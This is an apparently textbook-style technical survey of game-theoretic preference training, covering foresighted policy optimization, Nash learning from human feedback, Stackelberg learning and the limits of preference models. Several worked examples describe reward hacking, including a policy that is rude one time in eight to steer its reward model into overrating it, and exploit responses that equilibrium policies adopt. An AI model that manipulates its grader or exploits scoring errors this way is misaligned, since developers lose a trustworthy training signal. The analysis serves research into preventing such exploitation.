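Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on one response and H is the Hessian ∂²L/∂φ². The *influence* I is the change in the reward model's weights if training gave that response slightly more emphasis, and ḡ is the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to those weights. The bonus therefore measures how much the policy's average score would rise if the reward model's training gave the response more emphasis.

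### Alignment collapse and ordinary retraining

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model learns from those responses. By the time the reward model has corrected one error, the policy has moved on to another, and true utility falls.

In a small version of their linear example, a policy chooses only the length of its answer, y pages. True utility is 4y − y², which peaks at 4 for a two-page answer. The reward model can only multiply length by a weight w, and it minimizes half the squared error between its score and true utility. A penalty of 0.1y² replaces the KL penalty.

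When answers are y pages long, refitting sets the weight to 4 − y, which makes the score exactly right at that length. At two pages the weight is 2, so moving to three pages appears to raise the policy's payoff from 3.6 to 5.1. Refitting at three pages lowers the weight to 1 and the payoff to 2.1, but a longer answer still looks better. With small steps, the answers keep getting longer until they reach 3.33 pages.

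| Whose training looks ahead | Length | True utility | Policy's deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.33 or 0 | 2.22 or 0 | 0 |
| Reward model's | 3.33 or 0 | 2.22 or 0 | 0 |
| Policy's | 1.82 | 3.97 | 8.26 |

At 3.33 pages, the reward model scores the answer correctly but misjudges answers of nearby lengths. It predicts that another page would add 0.67, while true utility is falling by 2.67 per page. A reward model that leads gains nothing, because its error is already zero at both outcomes. A policy that leads compares lengths by their scores after refitting, which are the true utilities, and chooses a nearly ideal length. Its large deviation gain is the apparent score increase from writing far longer answers if the reward model stayed fixed.

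Ordinary retraining therefore aims for a Nash equilibrium, at least a local one, and Gauthier and colleagues compare the point where it settles to performative stability. Retraining may also settle at a worse equilibrium or not settle at all. If the policy in the example optimizes fully before each refit, its answers jump from 2 pages to 10. The reward model then learns a negative weight for length, and the policy writes empty answers from then on.

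Retraining the reward model to convergence after every small policy update does not make the policy a leader, because each update still uses a gradient that treats the reward model as fixed. The length therefore still ends at 3.33 pages. In the earlier work on strategic classification, the slower player led because it judged its choices by results that already included the other side's response, which this gradient leaves out. The policy-led algorithms for world models leave it out too, so their resting points also satisfy the conditions for a Nash equilibrium.

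The appendix of Gauthier and colleagues' paper analyzes a linear reward model in many dimensions. If the policy best-responds in every round and the reward model learns in small steps, the policy's response always stays on the line set by the reward model's initial weights. Under the paper's conditions, the response moves past the best point on that line before stopping. This proves that ordinary retraining can end badly, but the paper does not prove that the policy-led equilibrium is well aligned.

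### When foresight becomes manipulation

Gauthier and colleagues call the foresighted policy "naturally self-correcting" because it discounts responses that the reward model overrates. But their appendix also describes sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating it. The linear case shows how both can be true.

Let y be the policy's current response, written as a list of features, and y′ another response it might give. The score is r = w · y′, U is true utility, and the reward model minimizes half the squared error plus a penalty of (c/2)‖w‖². The exact steering bonus for y′ works out as

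[U(y′) − r(y′)] · (y · y′) / (‖y‖² + c)

The sign depends on both brackets in the numerator. If y′ has features similar to y, then y · y′ is positive, and an overrated response lowers the policy's reward. If its features point the opposite way, y · y′ is negative, and the overrated response raises the policy's reward, because the weight changes that lower that response's score also raise the score of what the policy usually writes.

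Suppose the reward model looks only at politeness. A polite response has a feature value of 1 and a true utility of 1. A rude one has a feature value of −1 and a true utility of −5. If the policy is rude with probability q, the best-fitting weight is 1 + 4q, and the policy's average score is

(1 − 2q)(1 + 4q) = 1 + 2q − 8q²

The policy's average score is highest at q = 1/8, so the foresighted policy is rude one time in eight. The rude responses get terrible ratings, which lead the retrained reward model to put more weight on politeness and score all the polite responses higher. Compared with ordinary retraining, under which the policy is always polite, the average score rises from 1 to 1.125 and true utility falls from 1 to 0.25.

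The policy-led equilibrium is therefore better aligned only under some conditions. The condition used above for world models is sufficient. It requires that, after the reward model is refitted to any policy's responses, the average score equals that policy's average true utility. The length example meets this condition, but the politeness example doesn't. It would if the reward model could add a constant to every score, since it could then fit both responses exactly, but comparisons cannot determine that constant.

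The penalty on the weights also breaks the condition by shrinking scores, though less for responses with larger features. In the length example, setting c = 4 moves the foresighted policy from 1.82 pages to about 2.3, past the ideal length. The foresighted policy still does much better than ordinary retraining, which produces answers 3.12 pages long at that setting.

Foresight also has no effect when the reward model fits its labels perfectly, because it then overrates no response relative to the labels. This is why the order of moves made no difference in the first example of the fluent wrong answer.

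### What foresighted policy optimization computes

To put the steering term to use, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimization*, or FPO, which adds the term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. Computing it exactly would require the inverse of the reward model's Hessian. They replace that matrix with the identity, the average gradient ḡ with the gradient for the response itself, and the refitted weights with the current ones. For squared error, the bonus becomes

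−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

The squared length of a gradient is never negative, so this version always penalizes overrated responses and rewards underrated ones. It would never make the policy in the politeness example rude. The approximation removes the incentive to manipulate, but experiments with FPO therefore do not test the exact policy-led equilibrium.

The formula requires true utility, which is normally unavailable. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last two checkpoints. If retraining lowered a response's score, the score was probably too high.

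The derivation of the exact term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, which guarantees a single best response and an invertible Hessian. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex. In a simulation with a small neural reward model, Gauthier and colleagues computed the Hessian at 81 checkpoints and found downward curvature at every one. The reward model was therefore not even at a local best response, so the formula for dφ\*/dθ did not describe how it would react. They also found that replacing the Hessian with the identity barely changed the direction of the steering correction on average. This supports using the shortcut to approximate the formula, but does not show how well the formula predicts actual retraining.

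In the same simulation, ordinary retraining stayed far from the best response when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, while FPO with access to true utility came close to it. Two simpler changes, enlarging the layers to 256 units and keeping all past training data, each largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping only the 500 most recent samples was not consistently better than keeping one. The policy has less opportunity to exploit or steer a reward model that can represent true utility and is still trained on the data that corrected its past errors.

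### Foresight and extra information in the language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds of training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt, and they trained it on the one with the highest score. Ordinary retraining used the reward model's score, and the two versions of FPO added their corrections to it. In all three cases, a *preference oracle*, another language model used in place of human annotators, labeled the data for retraining. They retrained only the last layer of the reward model.

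They then compared the answers of the three trained models to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the oracle against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 0.029 |
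| FPO with the oracle against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The evidence for lookahead is weak. A two-sided test would give p = 0.057, and each method had only one training run, so the p-values do not account for variation between runs.

FPO with the oracle also had an information advantage. It consulted the oracle about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas the other two methods used the oracle only after the choice, to label data for the reward model. With squared error, the corrected score is

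(1 − a) · r + a · U, where a = γ‖∇r‖²

When a = 1, this equals true utility. In the paper's linear simulation, a is 1.2 at the ideal response, so the policy is mostly optimizing true utility directly. The language-model version uses comparisons instead, but it also adds the oracle's verdict to the selection.

Lookahead FPO, which had the same information as ordinary retraining, had a net lead of 41 questions, compared with 184 for FPO with the oracle. If foresight explains all of the smaller lead, it accounts for about a fifth of the larger one. The oracle's extra information may not explain all of the rest, because lookahead only estimates the reward model's errors. But its estimates had the right direction about 93% of the time, so mistakes about which responses were overrated probably explain little of the gap.

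The result is also harder to interpret because the oracle was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it rated a response by the probability that model assigned to the text. Using it therefore pulled the policy back toward its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. FPO with the oracle also gave some evasive answers. Asked which Gulf state is called "the United what?", it replied that it had no information, while the other two models correctly named the United Arab Emirates. The judge's instructions were to penalize confident falsehoods, which favors a model that declines to answer.

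A fourth training run that picked whichever of the eight responses the oracle rated highest, without any steering term, could separate the two explanations. If that run did as well as FPO with the oracle, the advantage would come from consulting the oracle more often. The paper does not include this run. It also does not include a comparison with the untrained model, so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining made the language model worse than it was at the start.

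## Policy against policy: Nash learning from human feedback, from 2023

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which came from Google DeepMind and first circulated in 2023, proposed a game between two policies. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a preference model determines which response wins. The preference model stays fixed, so it is not a player in the game, unlike a grader that developers retrain during training.

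### The preference game

Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the preference model's probability that people prefer response y to response y′ for prompt x. The model is *antisymmetric*:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x)

Averaging over prompts and over both policies' responses gives P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of policy π over policy π′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π\* that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

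The first player receives its win rate and the second receives the rest, so their payoffs always add up to 1. Von Neumann's theorem applies to constant-sum games like this one, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π\*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the same game as a matrix P of win probabilities, where antisymmetry means that every entry of P plus its transpose is 1. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the value of the game is 1/2 and no rival can beat π\* more than half the time.

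The version used in training adds a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

The payoffs still add up to 1, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Without the penalty there can be many. If people are indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy is an equilibrium policy, whereas the penalty singles out the reference policy. The penalized equilibrium satisfies

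π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π\* | x) / τ)

This is the same weighting as in reward-model training, with a response's win rate against π\* itself in place of its score.

### A cycle that no reward model can represent

A reward model ranks all responses in a single order, so it cannot represent *intransitive* preferences, in which people prefer a first response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such cycles can arise even when each person is consistent. If three annotators rank three responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, two of the three prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

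Munos and colleagues compare the two kinds of training on a slightly different population, with three groups that each care about only one pair of responses. Suppose the first group makes up 30% of annotators and the other two make up 35% each. The first prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. On the other pairs, annotators choose at random. Response 2 then beats response 1 with probability 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. By the same calculation, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with probability 0.675.

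If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives response 1 the highest score, because its average win rate against the other two is 51.25%, compared with 50% for response 3 and 48.75% for response 2. The scores differ by a few hundredths, but a policy that maximizes its expected score without a KL penalty gives response 1 every time. In the preference game, a rival could beat that policy 65% of the time by always giving response 2, so the policy's deviation gain is 0.15.

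The Nash policy has to leave every rival with a win rate of exactly one half. If it gives the responses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then rivals that always give response 1 or always give response 2 break even when

0.175 p₃ = 0.15 p₂ and 0.15 p₁ = 0.175 p₃

The solution is 35% each for responses 1 and 2 and 30% for response 3.

Munos and colleagues consider this mixture better aligned with the diversity of the population. It also changes smoothly as the population changes. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, the Nash policy moves to 32%, 32% and 36%. The policy trained on the reward model instead switches from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2.

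But the mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size, because in a three-way cycle each response's probability depends on how lopsided the contest between the other two is. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1 and has no opinion about response 3, yet its growth made response 3 more common.

Maximizing average score and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies even when preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and a policy may give the second response only if it gives the first twice as often. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. A policy that always gives the third response scores only 0.69 but beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. A win rate can't exceed 100%, however large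 the lead in score, so high scores on some responses make up for low scores on others less than they do in an average score.

### Dependence on the training data

Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses developers collected for annotation. When a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot fit the preferences exactly, its best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. Changing that policy changes the averages and therefore the scores.

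Suppose the annotators never compare responses 1 and 2 in the cycle above. The reward model learns from the other pairs that 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, so it scores 1 above 2 by about 1.46. This predicts that people prefer response 1 to response 2 81% of the time, but they actually do so 35% of the time. Omitting a different pair gives response 2 or response 3 the highest score instead.

A preference model estimates, separately for each pair of responses, the probability that one is preferred to the other. The correct probability doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Munos and colleagues therefore expect developers to be able to keep a preference model between rounds of training and add new data to it, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model. But a preference model would be fully independent of the source of the responses only if it were ideal and had unlimited data. In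 practice, it also has to extrapolate to pairs missing from its training data.

### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

Training a policy against its current self doesn't reliably reach the equilibrium. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep shifting from each response to the one that beats it. Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues designed *Nash-MD* so that the latest policy converges, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that limit the size of each update.

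For a single prompt, with learning rate η, one round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy πₜ with the reference policy geometrically: m(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
3. Shift probability from the mixture toward responses with high win rates: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m)).

The third step, the mirror-descent update, yields the policy that maximizes η times the win rate against m, minus the KL divergence from m.

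The following table shows one round for a symmetric cycle in which response 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with probability 2/3. The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, which is also the equilibrium. The example uses η = 1 and τ = 0.1.

| Response | Current policy | Mixture | Win rate against mixture | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 57.3% | 50.0% | 57.3% |
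| 2 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 56.0% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 44.0% | 20.1% |

Response 2 gains the most because it beats the response that the policy gives too often. Close to the equilibrium, each round reduces the policy's distance from it by about 10%. With τ = 0, nothing pulls the policy toward the reference policy, and the same update increases that distance by about half a percent each round.

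Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the distance after T rounds satisfies

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound is weak for small penalties. At τ = 0.008, the value used in their experiments, it takes about 125,000 rounds to fall below 1, but they trained for 10,000 steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, later proved that another method, optimistic multiplicative weights, converges without a penalty to the equilibrium of the original game. After an initial phase, its error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Their result requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, as in the cycle above.

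The language-model version of Nash-MD simplifies the theory. It mixes the two policies one token at a time, which isn't quite the same as mixing whole responses, and takes a single gradient step where the theory calls for a full update. It also replaces ητ in the mixture with a separate setting, β. The policy plays against itself at β = 0 and against the reference policy at β = 1.

### The summarization experiment

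Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model was about 78% accurate and the reward model about 76%. They then trained smaller policies and had Google's PaLM 2 Large language model judge 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies.

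| Opponent during training | Win rate over the policy trained on the reward model |
|---|---|
| Itself (β = 0) | 48.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so only the policies with β = 0.125 and 0.375 clearly beat the policy trained on the reward model. The policy trained only against the fixed reference policy beat the reference policy 94.3% of the time, but lost to every other trained policy in the comparison.

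These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, Munos and colleagues did not claim that the results showed Nash learning was superior. The two kinds of training used different graders, and the researchers had not fully tuned each method.

### Successors and a recent result

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) list eight other methods that seek a Nash equilibrium of the preference game, and re-implement one of them, Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a judge rates them alongside a response from a stronger teacher model. The policy then trains with direct preference optimization on pairs of responses whose ratings differ clearly.

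After three rounds, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. But GPT-4o was the teacher and also the judge in both training and the final test, and each result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues also stress that the practical procedure lacks the convergence guarantees of the theoretical version, so a higher win rate isn't evidence that the policy is near an equilibrium.

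Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, replace the single opponent with several, such as earlier versions of the policy. They argue that training against one opponent at a time makes the policy oscillate and explore too narrowly.

### A follower that sees the answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, made the two policies take turns. The leader π answers the prompt with y. The follower ω sees both the prompt and y, and tries to write a response y′ that people prefer. The game is

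max over π of min over ω of { E[P(y ≻ y′ | x) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω₀)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

where τ_L and τ_F are the two players' KL coefficients and ω₀ is the follower's reference policy.

In Conitzer's Stackelberg games, the follower doesn't see which action the leader draws, and under that rule the order of moves would not change the value of a constant-sum game like this one. Here the follower sees the drawn response, so randomizing no longer protects the leader, just as it wouldn't protect a rock-paper-scissors player who had to show a hand first.

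The leader's problem therefore becomes ordinary reward maximization. For a fixed prompt, the follower's best reply to y depends only on y, so each answer has a definite value to the leader:

r(x, y) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over the follower's best replies

Without KL penalties, the leader can play optimally by always giving one highest-value answer, and the follower by giving one fixed reply to each answer. So there is an equilibrium without randomization, though there may be others. With positive penalties and reference policies that can produce every response, there is only one equilibrium, and both policies randomize in it because each keeps some of its reference policy's variety.

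In the cycle from Munos and colleagues, a leader that gives response 1 faces response 2 and wins 35% of the time. If it gives response 2 or 3, it wins only 32.5% of the time. The leader therefore always gives response 1, which is also the reward model's choice when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The leader's choice can also change abruptly. Once the first group grows to 36%, response 1 wins only 32% of the time, and the leader switches to response 2 or 3, each of which wins 34% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues see consistency as an advantage of a deterministic solution, but such a solution can switch abruptly, which the Nash policy avoids.

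The follower is useful after training because it can keep revising answers. Suppose three equally large groups have the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and a user wants response 1. Independent samples from the Nash policy include response 1 56% of the time after two tries and 70% after three. If the leader answers first and the follower then revises, response 1 appears 67% of the time after two tries and always after three, because the follower moves around the cycle. Sampling without repeats would do equally well in this example, but avoiding repeats is harder with real text, and a follower could learn to make useful changes.

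### Training two policies in one model

Pásztor and colleagues train both players at once by gradient steps, with the leader raising its own payoff and the follower lowering the leader's payoff. The follower's steps are κ times as large, so it can adapt before the leader has changed much. This *two-timescale* design makes the slower player the leader, as with the spam filters.

To save memory, one language model serves as both leader and follower. As follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" κ weights the follower's part of the loss. For policies represented as tables of probabilities, the average policy over training is known to converge, but Pásztor and colleagues have no guarantee that the policies themselves do (last-iterate convergence). The curvature conditions needed for convergence also may not hold for a neural network's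 weights.

They first trained Qwen2.5 models with a preference model built from five reward models, which score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each reward model casts one vote, with simpler and shorter answers preferred on the last two. Among 20 responses to each test prompt, these votes produced at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. The same preference model judged the results:

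| Model size | Leader over starting model | Follower over starting model | Leader over Nash-MD | Follower over Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4% | 80.0% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 81.3% | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 68.1% | 82.1% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

Pásztor and colleagues conclude that the leader matches or exceeds standard baselines, but against Nash-MD this holds only for the smallest model. At the two larger sizes, the leader clearly lost to Nash-MD, and the follower only matched it, despite needing two generations for each answer. They think a different κ could bring the leader closer to Nash-MD but make the follower worse. The 3-billion-parameter leader was also still improving when they stopped training.

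The evidence that the follower learns to revise is stronger. At the smallest size, its revisions beat Nash-MD's answers 60% of the time. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own answers, its revisions won only 49.3% of the time, so prompting alone did not help.

The 8-billion-parameter test started from a Llama 3.1 model that the Tülu 3 project had fine-tuned on demonstrations, and used a 70-billion-parameter judge as the preference model. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check.

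| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The follower's answers scored highest on AlpacaEval and lowest on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The longer prompt may partly explain the low IFEval score, since the starting model's score also fell, to 59.9%, when it acted as follower. The comparison did not include Nash-MD, so it doesn't show which of the two games works better at this size. Pásztor and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

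### The grader is not a player

Nash learning and Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback are both named for a game between policies, in which the preference model only sets the payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual sequence for Nash learning, in which developers first fit the preference model to comparisons and then look for the equilibrium it defines.

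| Game | Players | Role of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Two policies, moving simultaneously | Fixed rule for deciding who wins |
| Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback | Leader policy and follower policy | Fixed rule for deciding who wins |
| PARL | Reward model leads, policy follows | Player |
| Foresighted policy optimization | Policy leads, reward model follows | Player |

These games are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Wu and colleagues describe a well-aligned policy in Nash learning as "an optimal strategy that competing policies cannot exploit". Here "exploit" refers to deviation gain, which is how much a player could gain by switching policies. Such a policy may still exploit errors in the preference model.

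Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, object that standard methods treat a learned preference model as correct, although small errors in it can reverse which response wins. In their game, the policy plays against an adversary that chooses both the rival policy and the preference model, which can change during the game but must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the estimated one.

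In the inspection game, a grader that led could deter exploitation by committing to strict checks. This benefit of commitment doesn't carry over to Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, where the leader is a policy trying to win comparisons and neither player commits to checks.

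## Why beating every other policy does not protect the preference model

No rival can beat a Nash policy more than half the time under the preference model. Munos and colleagues suggested, in one sentence of their review of earlier work, that training on preferences instead of a learned score also has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", but their experiments did not test this.

The suggestion that beating every other policy protects the preference model has some support, because win rates have a ceiling. If a reward model scores an exploit at 50 and good responses at 2, a policy that uses the exploit on one prompt in a hundred raises its average score by 0.48. In a preference game, the same exploit can add at most half a percentage point to the policy's win rate over an evenly matched rival. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ceiling also limits how much training can change the ratio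 between two responses' probabilities, to a factor of at most exp(1/τ). This is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, it is about 10⁵⁴ and the limit has no practical effect.

A preference model also avoids the errors that come from forcing preferences onto a single scale, as in the earlier cycle of three responses. And a Nash policy can mix responses. An exploit that beats one good response but loses to another can't become the policy's only response, because a rival would then win by always giving the response that beats the exploit.

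But this last argument works only if the preference model correctly judges that some response beats the exploit.

### An exploit that beats every response

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and an exploit, X. The preference model is right about A and B but overrates X:

| Comparison | People | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% |
| X over A | 5% | 60% |
| X over B | 10% | 60% |

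Without a KL penalty, the only Nash policy always gives X. Under the preference model, no rival beats it more than half the time, so its deviation gain is zero. But people would prefer A to X 95% of the time, so under their preferences a rival that always gives A raises the deviation gain to 0.45, out of a possible 0.5.

The ceiling on win rates doesn't protect the preference model, because the size of X's lead doesn't matter. The Nash policy would always give X even if the model had X beating A and B only 50.1% of the time. The self-play payoff can't be used to detect the problem either, since a policy wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself whether both give A or both give X.

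The leader in Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback also chooses X. If it gives A, the follower replies with X and the leader wins 40% of the time. If it gives B, the follower replies with A and the leader wins 30%. If it gives X, the leader wins at least 50% whatever the follower does. A reward model fitted to the same erroneous preferences would also score X highest, so all three formulations choose X here. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Nash learning, relies on a well-specified and representative preference function.

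### An exploit inside a cycle

An exploit doesn't have to beat every other response. Suppose the model instead has A beating B 70% of the time, X beating A 60% and B beating X 60%. Now every response loses to another one, so the Nash policy has to mix. Let a, b and x be the probabilities of the three responses. Rivals that always give A or always give B break even when

0.2b = 0.1x and 0.1x = 0.2a

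The solution is a policy that gives X half the time, even though the preference model prefers B to X, and gives A and B a quarter of the time each. If a rival policy always gave A, people would prefer its answer 77.5% of the time.

X is so common because, as in the earlier cycle, a response's share depends on the margin between the other two. The widest margin is A's lead over B, which the model ranks correctly. If the model gave A a 90% chance of beating B, the policy would produce X two-thirds of the time. At 55%, it would produce X only a fifth of the time. The policy therefore uses the exploit more often when the model distinguishes more sharply between the two good responses.

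A reward model fitted to the same preferences would do better here. If the data compare all pairs equally often, A has the highest average win rate, 55%, so a policy trained on the reward model without a KL penalty always gives A. This is partly luck, because the reward model would favor X if X beat A 80% of the time. But the example shows that a richer description of preferences can make exploitation worse when some of those preferences are wrong.

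Correcting one of the two errors helps only partly. If the model correctly predicted that people prefer B to X 90% of the time, the Nash policy would still give X two times in seven, because the model would still wrongly predict that people usually prefer X to A.

### Why a KL penalty can help

Now add a KL penalty to the first example. Suppose the reference policy gives A 50% of the time, X 0.01% of the time and B otherwise. At the penalized equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(win rate/τ), so A and X are equally likely when

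τ = (X's win rate − A's win rate) / ln(0.5/0.0001)

When A and X share almost all the probability equally, X wins 55% of the time against the policy and A wins 45%. The logarithm is 8.52, so τ is about 0.0117. Other values of τ give the following policies:

| τ | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.13% |
| 0.02 | 97.1% | under 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.0117 | about 50% | under 0.1% | about 50% |
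| 0.008 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 96.7% |

The policy gives the best response almost every time at τ = 0.05, but it gives the exploit almost every time at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used.

The protection comes from X's rarity in the reference policy. If the reference policy gave X 1% of the time and B 49%, then at τ = 0.05 the trained policy would give X about 12% of the time instead of 0.13%. If the reference policy gave A and X 45% of the time each, the trained policy would give X more often than A at every value of τ. The preference model has X winning 60% of the time in all these cases, so the game contains no information that X is a bad response. The penalty would just as strongly suppress an equally rare response that really was better than A.

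Munos and colleagues justify the penalty by citing cases where the preference model is more accurate on responses like the reference policy's, or where the reference policy is known to be safe.

### Data on rivals the policy would never imitate

A preference model is likely to make its worst errors on responses that rarely appear in its data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) warns that fitting a preference model to a fixed dataset and then computing its Nash policy typically leads to severe over-optimization. The learned model prefers the resulting policy, but the policy may do badly under people's actual preferences, because strong optimization pushes it toward response pairs on which the model's estimates are unreliable.

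Nash policies also need more data than policies trained on scores. With scalar rewards, it can be enough for the data to cover the responses of one good policy, because a cautious training method avoids whatever the data don't cover. A Nash policy must also do well against responses it would never give, so the data must cover those too.

Suppose developers have compared only A and B, and people are evenly split between them. Nobody has compared either with a third response, C, and there are two possibilities:

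| | C's win rate over A | C's win rate over B | A Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 25% | 100% | Always A |
| Second possibility | 100% | 25% | Always B |

In both cases the data cover a Nash policy, but comparisons of A and B look the same in both, so collecting more of them can't show which case is true. If the second case is true, a policy that always gives A loses every time to C. The safest policy gives all three responses equally often, and even then some rival wins 58% of the time.

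*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs two problems that differ only in people's true preferences. In both, the data policy gives each response at least half as often as some Nash policy does. The paper proves that every training method fails on at least one of the problems, regardless of the amount of data, even if developers know that one of two preference models is correct. Failing here means that the best rival wins at least 53% of the time on average. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to several agents learning from preferences, and *SquareχPO* (2025), which covers private and corrupted labels, starts from the same limitation.

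*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also describes a method that doesn't need complete coverage. It fits a preference model to the data, then trains the policy by self-play with a penalty that combines KL and chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio π/π₀, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. The combined penalty is designed to keep each response's probability below about 1 + 1/β times its reference value, so with β = 0.01, a response as rare as X could reach only about 1%. The method works if, for every policy, the data cover a rival that does nearly as well against that policy as the best possible rival does. The data in the example with C don't meet this condition.

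### How a small average error can hide a large one

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) measure the problem in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. Their methods leave the language model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, the methods sample N responses from the reference policy, use a preference model to compare every pair, and compute a Nash policy over the samples. One method, Best-of-Nash, solves the game exactly with a linear program, and the other approximates the solution by self-play.

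Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference policy. Let C be the *universal coverage*, which for a finite set of responses is 1 divided by the reference probability of the rarest one. With enough samples, Best-of-Nash guarantees that, under people's true preferences,

best rival's win rate ≤ 1/2 + 1.5 · ε · C

In the first example, the preference model looks excellent by the usual measure. Its errors on X are 0.55 and 0.50, but X is so rare that ε is only 0.0074. Because C is 10,000, the bound is about 112, which guarantees nothing, since a win rate can't exceed 1. The bound also requires more than 220,000 samples. With that many, X is almost certain to appear, and the Nash policy then puts all its probability on X.

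Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. In their construction, the reference policy gives K responses equally often, and the preference model may be wrong about just one pair, an error that becomes small when averaged over all pairs. With 100 responses and an average error of about half a percentage point, no method can guarantee that the best rival wins less than 58% of the time. Poor coverage is a bigger problem for general preferences than for scalar rewards, where the best achievable error grows only with the square root of coverage, and only the coverage of the policy used for comparison matters.

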